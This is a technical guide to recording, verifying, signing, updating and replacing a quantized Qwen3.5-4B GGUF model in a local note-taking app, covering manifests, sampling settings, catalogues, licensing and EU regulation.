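    trainer: Qwen
    converter: bartowski
    base_model: Qwen/Qwen3.5-4B
    base_commit: unknown
    quantization:
      name: Q4_K_M, with changes
      recipe: <precision of each tensor, from the file's header>
      calibration_sha256: <SHA-256 of the calibration file>
      software: llama.cpp b9222
      compiler: unknown
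    licence: Apache-2.0
    runtime: llama.cpp <release included in the app>
    chat_template_sha256: <SHA-256 of the reviewed template>
    thinking: false
    system_prompt: Summarise the note in one sentence.
    sampling:
      min_p: 0
      presence_penalty: 0
      repetition_penalty: 1
      temperature: 0.7
      top_k: 20
      top_p: 0.8
    context_length: 32768
    tests: <test set, number of notes, failures>
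    date: 2026-12-05
    reason: Highest score in the note test among
      models that run in 8 GB of memory
```

These fields support quite different claims, and for some of them users have to take the maker's word.

| Fields | Claim | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Repository, commit, file name | bartowski published the file at this address | Anyone, while the repository exists |
| Size, SHA-256 | This is the file the maker tested | Anyone can compare a copy with the hash, but only the maker knows which file it tested |
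| Trainer, base model | The weights come from Qwen's model | Anyone who compares the two sets of weights |
| Converter | bartowski made the file | Anyone can see which account published it; a signature would be stronger evidence |
| Base commit | The converter started from this version of Qwen's release | bartowski, or someone who repeats the whole conversion |
| Quantization | These inputs produce the file | Anyone who rebuilds it |
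| Licence | Users and vendors may use the model on these terms | Anyone who reads the licence of both the original and the conversion |
| Runtime, template, thinking, system prompt, sampling, context length | The app runs the model this way | Anyone who can inspect the app or record its requests |
| Tests | The model passed | Anyone, if the maker publishes the notes and the marking rules |
| Date, reason | The maker chose this model then, for this reason | Users can judge the reason but not confirm it |

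The record should give each file's exact size, because different files can round to the same size. Muniment's Q4_K_M version of Qwen3.5-4B and bartowski's Q4_0 version, which uses an older and simpler quantization scheme, both round to 2.78 GB.

"Unknown" means that the maker looked for a value and couldn't find one. The base commit is unknown because bartowski names only Qwen's repository. Entering the repository's newest commit, 851bf6e, because Muniment started from it would present a guess as a fact. The gap probably matters little in this case. According to Qwen's file list, the repository has only five commits, and the newest one changed the README but not the weights. The maker can add that as a comment.

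The manifest has two entries for llama.cpp, one for the release bartowski used to convert the file and one for the release the app runs, because the two may differ. If summaries go wrong after an app update that did not change the model file, the maker should check the second entry first.

Some publishers already provide part of this information. LM Studio's *Qwen3-4B-GGUF* gives the llama.cpp release, b5200, along with its credits. Tin Nguyen Lab's *Qwen3.5 9B GGUF* is a mirror that supports an app's option to install a local model, so it is close to a vendor's record. It adds the exact commit of the repository it copied and warns that the matching hash doesn't show whether the converter quantized Qwen's weights faithfully, a warning more useful to readers than a "verified" badge.

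### Why the settings belong in the record

A hash identifies the weights, but the same weights can produce very different text under different settings. Qwen3.5-4B, for instance, writes out its reasoning before each answer unless the app turns this off through a setting in the chat template. Qwen's examples allow up to 81,920 tokens for a reply with reasoning and 32,768 for one without.

Users could turn off reasoning in the older Qwen3 models by typing `/nothink` in a message, but Qwen3.5 does not officially support this. If the app's maker upgraded from Qwen3 and kept the old command in the system prompt, the model could fill the available space with reasoning and never reach the summary, even though every hash still matched.

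The context length, the amount of text the model can take in at once, is part of the same decision. Qwen3.5-4B can handle 262,144 tokens, but a longer context needs more memory. Qwen recommends at least 128,000 tokens to preserve the model's reasoning ability. With reasoning off, the manifest's 32,768 tokens are enough for a very long note of roughly 24,000 English words.

Qwen also recommends four sets of sampling settings, which control how the runtime picks each token:

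| Use | Temperature | top_p | Presence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning, general tasks | 1.0 | 0.95 | 1.5 |
| With reasoning, precise coding | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Without reasoning, general tasks | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Without reasoning, reasoning tasks | 1.0 | 0.95 | 1.5 |

The model card lists these values, but Qwen's repository has no `generation_config.json`, the file where trainers usually store such settings for programs to read. An app that relies on the repository's files would miss these values, and its runtime would use its own defaults.

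The differences can affect facts as well as style. With temperature T and presence penalty c, the runtime makes the probability of token i proportional to:

exp((zᵢ − c × sᵢ) / T)

Here zᵢ is the score the model gives the token, and sᵢ is 1 if the token has already appeared in the reply and 0 otherwise. A lower temperature favours the most likely token. The presence penalty discourages repetition. With a top_p of 0.8, the runtime keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 80% and discards the rest.

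Suppose a model is writing a summary that has already correctly given Friday as the day of a meeting, and it is about to mention the day again. For simplicity, the model has only two candidates.

| Settings | Friday | Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no other settings | 90% | 10% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 96% | 4% |
| Temperature 0.7, top_p 0.8 | 100% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.7, top_p 0.8, presence penalty 1.5 | 73% | 27% |

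The last row uses Qwen's recommended values for general tasks without reasoning. The penalty makes Friday less likely because the summary has already used the word, and the wrong day now appears more than a quarter of the time. Real cases involve many more candidates, and the model is often more certain than this. Still, Qwen sets the penalty to zero for precise coding, presumably because code has to repeat names exactly. Summaries have to repeat dates and names exactly too, so the example manifest uses zero. The maker then has to test that the summaries don't start repeating themselves.

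Templates can also change a model's style unnoticed. LocalAI is an open-source program that runs models on the user's own hardware. The documentation for its catalogue, *Model Gallery*, describes a model called Sharp-Spark-X2.5-4B, whose built-in template adds an instruction to be terse. A vendor who replaced that template with a standard one would get longer answers from the same weights and might blame the quantization.

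The runtime may not apply the settings on record. Some older LocalAI installations have the context length in the wrong part of the configuration file, where LocalAI ignores it. LocalAI also reduces a recommended model's context length if the user's machine has too little memory. The target is 32,768 tokens, and LocalAI treats a model as unsuitable if fewer than 16,384 fit. A long note that works for one user may therefore be too long for another user of the same recommended model.

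The maker can catch such problems by running one fixed note through the finished app and saving the exact text the runtime passes to the model, together with the sampling values used. If a later version produces a different record for the same note, something has changed, even if nobody edited the manifest.

### A readable page

The simplest way to publish the manifest is a web page or a model card. People can read it without special tools, and the maker can explain choices in full sentences. But programs can't rely on free text, and an author can leave parts out.

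Liang and colleagues (2024) found in *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* that people publishing models on Hugging Face filled in the model card's training section most often and its sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. Hugging Face has grown enormously since the researchers collected their data, so the exact rates may have changed.

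Cards for GGUF files are no better, since few of those in Liu and Tsai's more recent survey described the conversion in any detail. A vendor who copies facts from cards will therefore have many unknown fields, and should leave them visible.

### A catalogue

A catalogue stores the same facts in fixed fields, so an app can install a model from it directly. LocalAI's catalogue has an entry for each model that lists its files, their hashes and the settings for running the model. LocalAI also has a shorter list of recommended models, with one default and two alternatives for each class of hardware. Every recommendation must include a one-line reason.

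One LocalAI entry, for bartowski's Q4_K_M version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, lists only the file's name, its SHA-256 hash and an address without a commit. If bartowski replaces the file, new users download the replacement, the hash check fails, and they can't install the model until someone edits the entry, which is inconvenient but safe. For some newer entries, such as Qwopus3.8 Flash V2, LocalAI also pins the download to a commit.

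LocalAI has automated part of the work of keeping those hashes up to date. For example, a bot wrote the checksum update in *chore(model-gallery)* (2025). Automatic updates keep downloads working, but if nobody tests the new file first, the recorded hash shows only what the publisher was offering on the day of the update. The note-taking app's maker should have a program report a changed hash and let a person decide whether to accept it.

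LocalAI may also choose among several versions of a model. Other things being equal, it installs the largest one that fits in the machine's memory. This suits a general-purpose program, but two users who click the same entry can get different weights. A vendor who has tested only one file should name that version, which LocalAI allows.

Fixed fields don't guarantee good content either. An older public copy of LocalAI's catalogue had 924 models. Its entry for Qwen3.5-4B had no description, and its entry for the 0.8B version listed the licence as "unknown". For another Qwen3.5 model, the description field still contained the instruction for filling it in, "Describe the model in a clear and concise way".

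### CycloneDX and SPDX

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. Companies use these lists to find out, for example, which of their products contain a library with a newly discovered flaw. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both first covered ordinary software and later added support for AI models, CycloneDX in version 1.5 (2023) and SPDX in version 3.0 (2024).

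Here is part of the example manifest in CycloneDX:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "components": [{
    "type": "machine-learning-model",
    "publisher": "bartowski",
    "name": "Qwen_Qwen3.5-4B-GGUF Q4_K_M",
    "version": "<commit identifier>",
    "hashes": [{
      "alg": "SHA-256",
      "content": "<SHA-256 of the Q4_K_M file>"
    }],
    "licenses": [{"license": {"id": "Apache-2.0"}}],
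    "pedigree": {
      "ancestors": [{
        "type": "machine-learning-model",
        "publisher": "Qwen",
        "name": "Qwen3.5-4B"
      }],
      "notes": "Quantized with llama.cpp b9222"
    },
    "properties": [{
      "name": "notes-app:temperature",
      "value": "0.7"
    }]
  }]
}
```

The format records identity and ancestry well. A security tool with no information about the note-taking app can read the hash, compare it with a list of malicious files, and determine that the file is derived from Qwen's model.

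CycloneDX 1.6 has no dedicated field for the system prompt or for sampling settings such as temperature, so the vendor has to invent a property name. Another tool can display `notes-app:temperature` but can't interpret it. CycloneDX can describe the steps of a build, but it has no standard names for a calibration file or the precision of each tensor, so two vendors could describe the same conversion in ways that no program can compare.

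SPDX's hyperparameter field is for the values used to build a model, so the sampling temperature doesn't belong there. SPDX also has fields for limitations, performance measures and energy use, and it can link a model to its training data and the models it was derived from. Like CycloneDX, it has no obvious place for the vendor's reason for choosing one model over another.

Sharif objects that both formats document a model's lineage without cryptographically verifying it. A vendor can sign the whole document, but the signature doesn't prove that the stated lineage is true.

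For one small app, it makes sense to keep the full manifest as the original and generate the readable page and the bill of materials from it, because three documents edited by hand will eventually become inconsistent. LocalAI similarly generates the old version of its catalogue from the new one, and an automatic check fails if they differ.

### Delivering the manifest

The maker can build the manifest into the app. The manifest then works offline, and the installer's signature protects it. But if the maker discovers that a model is harmful, users stay exposed until they install a new version of the app, which could take weeks.

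An app that fetches the manifest from a server can receive notice of the problem the same day. Fetching the manifest also creates a new point of attack, because whoever controls the server can change a file's address and hash together. The maker should therefore sign the manifest, build the public key into the app, and keep the private key off the server.

LocalAI combines the two methods by fetching its list of recommended models and falling back to a short built-in list if the fetched one is missing or invalid. It also publishes a signed copy of the full catalogue. By default, LocalAI tries its own website first, then GitHub, and the signed copy only if both fail, so users whose connections work normally don't benefit from the signature.

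LocalAI handles failed checks on signed catalogues more carefully. If the signature is missing or wrong, it reports an error and refuses to use a saved copy. If the server is down, it uses the last copy that passed the current checks. The distinction is worth copying because it lets an app keep working offline without mistaking a bad signature for a network fault and so hiding an attack from its users.

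A check also has to be turned on to be useful. According to Di Giacinto, in *LocalAI 4.3*, that release added signature checks for backends, the programs LocalAI uses to run models. Strict checking was off by default, and the main catalogue did not yet contain the information it needed. Di Giacinto advised users to wait before turning it on, because it would have blocked their installations. The note-taking app's maker has an easier task, since it controls both the app and the manifest and can require a signature from the first release.

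### Preventing a return to an old version

A manifest's signature, like a model's, stays valid after the maker publishes a correction. Suppose version 13 of a manifest withdraws a file that was listed in version 12 because someone found malware in it. An attacker who controls the server can keep sending version 12. This is called a rollback attack.

The Update Framework (TUF), an open design for secure software updates, prevents this with version numbers. The app stores the version number of the newest manifest it has accepted and rejects any manifest with a lower one. A new installation has no stored number, so the installer should include the manifest that was current when the maker built it.

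The attacker can also block new versions without sending old ones, which is known as a freeze attack. The expiry date limits how long this can go undetected. The example manifest expires after 30 days, so an attacker can hide a withdrawal for up to that long. A shorter period is safer but requires more frequent signing.

TUF makes frequent signing practical by dividing the work between keys. One key, which its owner can keep offline, signs the list of files. A second key, on a server, signs a small timestamp file that identifies the newest version and expires quickly, perhaps after a day. Someone who steals only the second key can delay updates but can't add a file to the list.

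An attacker with a stolen key can also block updates by signing a manifest with version number 2,000,000,000. Every app that accepts it will refuse the maker's real version 14. TUF lets the maker recover by replacing the stolen key, after which clients discard the version numbers they stored under it.

For a manifest with three or four models, the maker could manage with one offline key, a version number and an expiry date. But using one of TUF's open-source libraries is safer than writing a simplified version, which might miss a case.

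The app should keep working after the manifest expires, because people use a note-taking app on planes and in places without a connection. It can keep running the installed model, tell the user that it couldn't check for warnings, and refuse to install new models until it gets a current manifest.

### Telling users about changes

A new recommendation can mean a new model file of several gigabytes or a change of a few bytes in the settings. The app should tell users which it is, because either can change their summaries. A useful notice gives the old and new models, the reason for the change and the size of the download.

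Keeping the template and settings in the manifest lets a vendor make small repairs without replacing the model file. Unsloth's *Qwen3.5 GGUF Benchmarks* (2026) reported a fault in the Qwen3.5 chat template that affected tool calling in every converter's files. A vendor who relied on the template inside the GGUF file had to wait for a new file and send it to every user, while one who supplied the template separately could send a corrected version of under 8 kB. The note-taking app gives its model no tools, so its maker could have explained in one sentence why users didn't need to do anything.

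LocalAI can also update a model's settings without downloading the weights again. It normally keeps the values the user has edited, tests whether the model loads with the new configuration, and restores the old one if it doesn't. An app that overwrote a user's settings would change that person's summaries without permission.

### Withdrawing a harmful model

Deleting an entry from the manifest stops new downloads but doesn't affect copies that users already have. LocalAI once removed an entry for an image model that could never have worked with the backend the entry specified. According to its documentation, users who had already installed the model have to remove the configuration themselves. For some models, even deleting the configuration leaves the downloaded files on disk so that LocalAI can reuse them.

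The note-taking app's maker should therefore keep the entry and change its status:

```yaml
- status: withdrawn
  sha256: <SHA-256 of the withdrawn file>
  date: <date of withdrawal>
  reason: <what the maker found, with a link to details>
  action: block
  replacement: <SHA-256 of another file in this manifest>
```

When the app finds a file with this hash, it stops loading the file, shows the reason and offers the replacement. Matching by hash also catches copies that the user has renamed or downloaded from another site. The app should compare the hashes on the user's device so the maker doesn't learn which models each user has.

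The action should fit the problem. A hidden trojan justifies blocking the file. If the model sometimes gets dates wrong, a warning is probably enough, and some users may prefer to wait for a better file. Deleting the file automatically is rarely a good idea, because the user may want to examine it or show it to someone else.

LocalAI has a broader way to withdraw signed items, a `not_before` date. When the maintainers move the date forward, LocalAI rejects every signature made before it. Di Giacinto explains that LocalAI uses the date instead of revocation because the certificates behind these signatures are too short-lived to revoke. The date works well if someone has misused the signing system for a while and nobody knows which items are affected. It is less suitable for one bad model, because the maintainers would have to re-sign all the older good ones.

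Sharif's draft standard includes signed revocation notices for stolen keys, but no equivalent for a model that turns out to be harmful. A withdrawal in the note-taking app's manifest also doesn't reach people who use the same file in another program, so the maker should report the problem to bartowski and Hugging Face as well.

### What the licence requires

Qwen released Qwen3.5-4B under the Apache 2.0 licence, and bartowski's repository has a tag for the same licence. It permits commercial use, modification and redistribution. Section 4 sets four conditions for anyone who distributes the model or a modified version:

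- Give recipients a copy of the licence.
- State prominently in any modified files that they have been changed.
- In source form, keep the existing copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices.
- If the original includes a NOTICE file, pass on its attribution notices.

If the app only has the user's computer download the file from bartowski's repository, the maker arguably isn't distributing the model. If the maker includes the file in the installer or keeps a mirror, the conditions clearly apply. Meeting them in every case is simplest, because it takes only a page in the app's "About" window.

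Muniment's repository is a good example of how to meet the second condition. According to its statement of changes, Muniment converted the weights to GGUF, then quantized them to Q4_K_M, and nobody retrained, merged, pruned or otherwise altered them. Tin Nguyen Lab passes on the licence with its mirrored file, includes a NOTICE file, and keeps the converter's original model card under another name. Qwen's repository for the 4B model contains a licence but no NOTICE file, so the last condition imposes no requirement there.

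A vendor can't assume that the next model will have the same terms. According to LocalAI, ThinkingCap Qwen3.8-27B has the PolyForm Small Business licence with an extra grant for personal use, although its name also includes Qwen. Another entry, Hemmingway-1, has a licence that forbids commercial use without a separate agreement. The documentation also states that LocalAI's official catalogue contains only openly licensed models, but these two don't qualify by the usual definition of an open licence. The vendor should therefore read the licence in the model's own repository rather than rely on a catalogue's general assurance.

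### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, applies to software that companies sell or otherwise supply commercially in the European Union. It would cover the note-taking app if its maker sells it there, wherever the maker is based. A hobbyist who gives an app away without any commercial purpose is generally exempt.

Its duties begin in stages:

| Date | What begins |
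|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting of actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties, including component records and security requirements |

The reporting duty is therefore already in force, and it also covers products that were on sale before the later date. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available. For a severe incident, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. Small and very small companies must report too, but authorities can't fine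 them for missing the 24-hour deadline.

A poor quantization that makes the app's summaries inaccurate is a defect but hardly a security vulnerability, so it probably doesn't trigger these rules. But if someone replaces the model with one whose template tricks users into running malware, as in the Mir2k files, the maker may well have to report it. Twenty-four hours is little time to find out which users have which file, and a manifest with exact hashes makes that much easier.

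From December 2027, manufacturers also need a software bill of materials in a common machine-readable format that covers at least the product's top-level dependencies. They must include it in the technical documentation for the authorities but don't have to publish it. llama.cpp is clearly such a dependency. The weights are less clear, because the Act defines software as consisting of computer code, and weights are numbers. It would be prudent to list the model anyway, since doing so adds only one entry and a GGUF file also contains a template, which is a script.

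Manufacturers will have to take care when choosing third-party components, including free ones, and report any vulnerability they find in a component to whoever maintains it. They must also keep the technical documentation for at least ten years, so the app's maker should archive every version of the manifest instead of overwriting it.

### When the EU AI Act treats a modifier as the provider

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document the model and have a copyright policy, among other things. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Qwen's model has many uses, so a converter or vendor that changes it may become a provider too.

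In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version. This happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations. The guidelines show how the Commission intends to apply the EU AI Act, but they are not legally binding.

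Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, or 2.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token for a model with four billion parameters. Reaching the fallback limit of 3.3 × 10²² operations would take about 1.4 trillion tokens. If the app's maker fine-tuned the model on 10 million tokens of meeting notes, the training would use less than 1/100,000 of the limit.

Quantizing a model, replacing its template or writing a system prompt involves no training, so by this test neither bartowski nor the app's maker becomes the provider of Qwen's model. Someone who does exceed the limit has to document only the modification.

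The maker is probably still the provider of an AI system, because the Act treats the finished app separately from the model inside it. The duties are light for a tool that summarises the user's own notes. If another company marketed the app for ranking job applicants, which the Act classes as a high-risk use, that company would become the provider of a high-risk system and have much heavier duties, even if it never changed the weights.

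## Letting users inspect and replace the model

Few people who use the note-taking app will ever read its manifest, so they need a screen in the app that shows which model writes their summaries. They also need a way to switch to a different model if they don't like that one.

### What a model screen can show

An ordinary user and an outside auditor can do quite different things with the same information:

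| On the screen | What an ordinary user can judge | What a technical user or auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| "Recommended" or "Your own model" | Whether the app's maker has tested it | Whether the signed manifest lists its hash |
| Trained by Qwen, converted by bartowski | Whether they are comfortable with those names | Whether the weights match Qwen's |
| Repository and commit | Very little | Whether the file exists at that address |
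| SHA-256 | Nothing, but they can copy it into a support request | Whether the file on the disk has this value |
| Licence | Whether they may use it at work, if the app adds a one-line summary | The full terms |
| System prompt | Whether they agree with the instruction | Whether the runtime receives it |
| Chat template | Very little | How it differs from Qwen's |
| Settings | Whether a long note will fit, if the app gives the limit in words | Whether each request contains these values |
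| File location and size | How much space the model takes up | The file itself, with other tools |
| "Runs on this device" | Whether summaries still work with the Wi-Fi off | Whether the app sends notes over the network |

The maker can put the first two rows, the licence and the last row on the main screen, and the rest behind a "Details" button. The system prompt is worth showing to everyone because it is in plain English and strongly affects the summaries.

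Firefox's assistant, Smart Window, similarly offers three models, labelled Fast, Flexible and Personalized, and gives each one's name, maker and a link to its model card. The labels come from the Firefox team's own comparisons, according to Mozilla's *Model choices in Smart Window*. For example, Google's gemini-2.5-flash-lite is "Fast" because it answered faster and more briefly than the other two. The models run on servers, but the same design would suit a local app.

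The screen should show what the app is using, which may differ from what came with the model. For example, Ollama sometimes formats the conversation with its own code and ignores the template packaged with the model. Ollama's *Show model details* therefore lists a `template_source` field next to the template.

An auditor usually doesn't have the user's laptop, so the app needs a button that copies all of these details as text. The auditor can then compare the copied hash with the one in the repository and read the template. To confirm that the app uses those values, the auditor has to run it and record what it passes to the runtime.

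### A log of what produced each summary

Suppose a user notices in June that a summary from March gives the wrong date for a contract. The app may have changed models twice since then, and the model screen shows only the current one. The maker can solve this with a log on the user's device that records the model and settings used for each summary.

The runtime's reply doesn't fully identify the model and settings that produced an output. A reply from Ollama includes the model's name, the time and the number of tokens, but no hash, template or sampling settings, and the same name may later refer to another file. Copying the model's configuration file into the log can also be misleading, because a program can override some settings. In LocalAI, for instance, a temperature sent with a request replaces the configured value for that request only, according to LocalAI's *Model Configuration*.

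The app should therefore write its own entry from the values it actually sends:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-05T09:14:02Z",
  "app_version": "<version of the app>",
  "model_sha256": "<SHA-256 of the Q4_K_M file>",
  "model_status": "recommended",
  "manifest_version": 12,
  "runtime": "llama.cpp <release included in the app>",
  "template_sha256": "<SHA-256 of the reviewed template>",
  "system_prompt": "Summarise the note in one sentence.",
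  "thinking": false,
  "sampling": {"temperature": 0.7, "top_k": 20, "top_p": 0.8,
    "min_p": 0, "presence_penalty": 0, "repetition_penalty": 1,
    "seed": 48213},
  "context_length": 32768,
  "prompt_tokens": 412,
  "note_sha256": "<SHA-256 of the note>",
  "summary_sha256": "<SHA-256 of the summary>"
}
```

An entry like this takes about a kilobyte, so five summaries a day add up to less than 2 MB a year. The seed is the number that starts the runtime's random choices. With the same seed, file, settings and computer, the maker can often reproduce the faulty summary. A different processor may round numbers differently, which can change the wording.

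The entry leaves out the note's text. LM Studio says its `lms log` command does record incoming and outgoing messages. Such a log is useful to a developer for a short time, but keeping it permanently would create a second copy of every note.

Even a hash can reveal something about a short note, because anyone with the log can hash likely sentences until one matches. The app should delete a note's log entry when the user deletes the note, and show users what an entry contains before they send it to support. The log is meant for finding faults, and it is weak evidence in a dispute because anyone with access to the laptop can edit it.

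### What five current products show

Firefox also runs some models on the user's device. Mozilla's *On-device AI models in Firefox* describes a page where users can see what each model is for and how large it is, follow a link to its model card, and remove it. Jan, a desktop chat program, gives users more help choosing a model. According to Jan's *Model Management*, the program marks each model "Fits", "May be slow" or "Won't fit" for the user's hardware and tags a default download as recommended.

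For each file a model uses, the model's page in LocalAI lists the file's size, the other models that use it, and whether it is missing, according to LocalAI's *Setting Up Models*. LM Studio keeps files in folders named after the publisher and model, as described in LM Studio's *Import Models*.

The table compares what the five products document:

| Product | What users can see | Where model files are | Hash or commit | Own file or other runtime |
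|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | Model, size, purpose, model card | The browser's private storage | Not on the models page | On-device features download from approved sources; Smart Window can connect to another runtime |
| LM Studio | Model list, template, default settings | `~/.lmstudio/models` | Neither in its model description format | Imports GGUF files; other apps can connect to its server |
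| Ollama | Size, quantization, licence, template, settings | `~/.ollama/models` on a Mac | SHA-256 for each model | Imports GGUF and safetensors; other apps can connect to it |
| Jan | Fit, quantization size, recommended tag | Its data folder, or the original place through a link | Neither in its model guide | Imports GGUF files; connects to cloud services |
| LocalAI | Files, sizes, missing files, configuration | The server's models folder | Optional SHA-256; commit for some model types | Accepts local files and several download sources; has many runtimes |

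Only Ollama and LocalAI document an identifier precise enough for an outsider to use, and both need some care. Ollama's SHA-256 value covers the model as Ollama packages it, which can include a template, settings and licence as well as the weights. It may therefore differ from the hash of bartowski's GGUF file, even if the package contains that exact file. Anyone comparing the two has to hash the GGUF file itself.

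LocalAI can turn a branch name into a fixed commit during installation and record that commit in the model's configuration. LocalAI first supported this for runtimes that load whole repositories, such as Transformers and vLLM. When a user installs a single GGUF file for llama.cpp by URL, LocalAI checks the file against a SHA-256 hash only if the configuration includes one.

LM Studio's *Introduction to model.yaml* describes the format used in the company's model catalogue. An entry can set the temperature, the context length and a switch for reasoning, but it identifies its source only by account and repository. One example lists three versions of Qwen3-8B that the program can choose from. The entry alone doesn't show which version a user got or what the repository contained at the time.

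Folder names in LM Studio aren't evidence of a model's origin. A user who imports a file can type any publisher's name, and one option in `lms import` tries to infer the folder from the file's name. If a stranger gives a file the same name as one from the publisher bartowski, it could therefore end up in a folder called `bartowski`.

Firefox checks its runtime more strictly than its models. According to Mozilla's *Architecture*, the browser verifies a hash when it downloads the WebAssembly programs that run some models. For the models, it records a size, a revision and an ETag (a label that a server attaches to one version of a file) to see whether its saved copy is current. For large files on Hugging Face, the ETag is the file's SHA-256 hash, so Firefox may already have the hash it would need to verify them.

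If a user removes a model from Firefox, the browser downloads it again the next time someone uses a feature that needs it. To prevent this, users have to block the feature, which also deletes its models, according to Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls*. An app with a delete button should explain beside the button what will happen after the model is deleted.

### The shared cache and the missing lookup

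Someone who uses LM Studio, Ollama, Jan and the note-taking app may have four copies of the same model file. If the file is nearly 3 GB, the three extra copies waste about 9 GB. Programs can avoid this by using the Hugging Face cache, which stores each file under its hash. The cache is normally in `~/.cache/huggingface/hub`, and users can move it with the environment variables `HF_HOME` or `HF_HUB_CACHE`.

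Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* documents the layout so that programmers can support it in any language. It also lists some of the software that does, including llama.cpp and LlamaBarn, a Mac app built on llama.cpp. A newer copy from Hugging Face adds oMLX, which runs models on Macs. None of the five products in the table is on the list, though the list is incomplete.

The forum post *Make Hugging Face the Source of Truth for Every Local AI App* describes a tool written by a user with hundreds of gigabytes of models. The tool keeps one copy of each model and links it to Ollama, LM Studio, Jan and llama.cpp. This saves space, but damage to that copy affects every program that uses it.

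The note-taking app would benefit from using the shared cache. It should still hash the file before first use, because a blob's name gives the hash the file had when it was downloaded, and any program on the laptop could have changed the file since. The app also has to handle another program deleting the file, and it shouldn't delete a shared file without asking the user.

The path of a cached file shows where it came from, but a file called `notes.gguf` on a USB stick has no such record. It would help if Hugging Face could look up a file's hash and list the repositories that contain it. A user asked for this in a 2025 forum thread, *Model File Lookup by SHA256 Hash*. Another user answered that no public interface for it existed, and Hugging Face gave no official reply despite several requests. Hugging Face may have added one since, so a maker should check its current documentation.

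Without a lookup, a technical user can crawl the site and build an index, but the person who made the request pointed out that this would put a lot of strain on Hugging Face's servers. An app can run a smaller check, comparing the hash with its own manifest and then with the hashes listed in a few repositories the user suggests. If nothing matches, the app should call the source unknown.

### Replacing the model step by step

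If a user has downloaded a different GGUF model and wants to use it in the note-taking app, the app can make the switch in seven steps.

1. **Import the file.** Jan lets the user link to the file or copy it, according to Jan's *Managing Models*, while LM Studio moves it unless the user asks for a copy or link. Copying is the safer default, because nobody can then change the model by editing the original. Links make sense for people short of space. The app should add the model to its list only once the whole file is in place.

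2. **Identify it.** The app computes the SHA-256 hash and looks for it among the manifest's recommended and withdrawn files. A recommended file gets its usual label, and the app treats a withdrawn one as the manifest directs.

3. **Check the format and memory.** The app confirms that the file is GGUF, that its size matches its header and that the runtime supports its architecture. LlamaCppEx, a package for using llama.cpp from the Elixir language, also recommends turning on the runtime's check of each tensor when the source is untrusted, because the code that reads the file is written in C++, where a malformed file can do more damage.

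4. **Choose the template and settings.** For a recommended file, the app uses the manifest's values. For any other, it starts with the template in the file and shows it to the user. Template and sampling settings should both be editable.

5. **Label it.** The app displays "Your own model" wherever it shows the model's name. Firefox likewise keeps its custom option apart from the three models Mozilla has tested and warns that Smart Window may not work as expected with it.

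6. **Test it.** The app summarises ten built-in notes, which takes under two minutes at ten seconds each, and shows the results next to those of the recommended model. This is far too few to find rare faults, but it catches a model that is plainly broken.

7. **Switch, or return.** The old model stays on the disk until the user accepts the new one. A single button brings back the recommended file together with its template and settings. If the new model crashes the app while loading, the app should start with the recommended one next time.

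The memory check is easy to get wrong because a model needs room for the text as well as the weights. In a standard language model, each layer stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token. The memory for these is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

Take a made-up model with 32 layers, 8 heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number. It needs 131,072 bytes for each token. With 2.8 GB of weights, the total depends heavily on the context length:

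| Context length | Weights | Keys and values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 2.8 GB | 0.5 GB | 3.3 GB |
| 32,768 tokens | 2.8 GB | 4.3 GB | 7.1 GB |

On a laptop with 6 GB free, the model fits in the first case but not in the second. LocalAI bases its graphics card recommendations on a context of 4,096 tokens, so a model it recommends may not fit in memory when the notes are long. Qwen3.5-4B needs less memory than this formula gives, because its state-space layers don't store keys and values for each token.

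Default settings can also change during an import. When LocalAI has to download the files, it adds recommended sampling values for the model's family if the user hasn't set any, but it stores the configuration as the user wrote it when the files are already on disk. The same model can therefore have a different temperature depending on whether LocalAI downloaded it.

Users can also **connect another runtime** instead of importing a file. Mozilla's *Custom Models in Smart Window* shows how to connect Firefox to Ollama by entering a local address and a model name. Its example, `qwen3.5:4b`, refers to the same base model as the note-taking app's, but not necessarily the same file. Raycast's *Local Models* explains that users of its launcher app can enter the address of an Ollama server elsewhere, such as a home machine with a better graphics card.

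The note-taking app then depends on settings it doesn't control. By default, Ollama gives a model a context of 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 English words), an eighth of what the manifest specifies, so a long note may lose its beginning without anyone noticing. The app should request the model's context length and hash when it connects, and log both.

The app should also find out where the model runs. Ollama's model list can include models that run on a remote server, and it has fields for their remote name and address. An app that treats every Ollama model as local could label a remote one "Runs on this device" while sending the notes to a server. Users can turn off Ollama's cloud features with the `disable_ollama_cloud` setting.

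### The right file with the wrong template

A user imports bartowski's exact Q4_K_M file into an old version of Ollama and connects the note-taking app. The file's hash matches the manifest, and the model fits in memory and loads without an error, but the summaries are useless.

The likely cause is Ollama's default template for imported models, which, according to older Ollama documentation, passed on only the user's text. This suits a model that just continues text, but a chat model also needs the markers from its own template.

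| Part of the input | With Qwen's template | With the bare template |
|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the instructions | Present | Missing |
| Summarise the note in one sentence. | Present | Missing |
| Markers between the instructions and the note | Present | Missing |
| The budget meeting is now on Friday. | Present | Present |
| Markers that close the note and open the reply | Present | Missing |

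The model receives one sentence and no request, so it will probably continue the note, perhaps with "Please bring the revised figures." The app saves this fluent sentence about a budget meeting as the summary, even though nobody gave that instruction.

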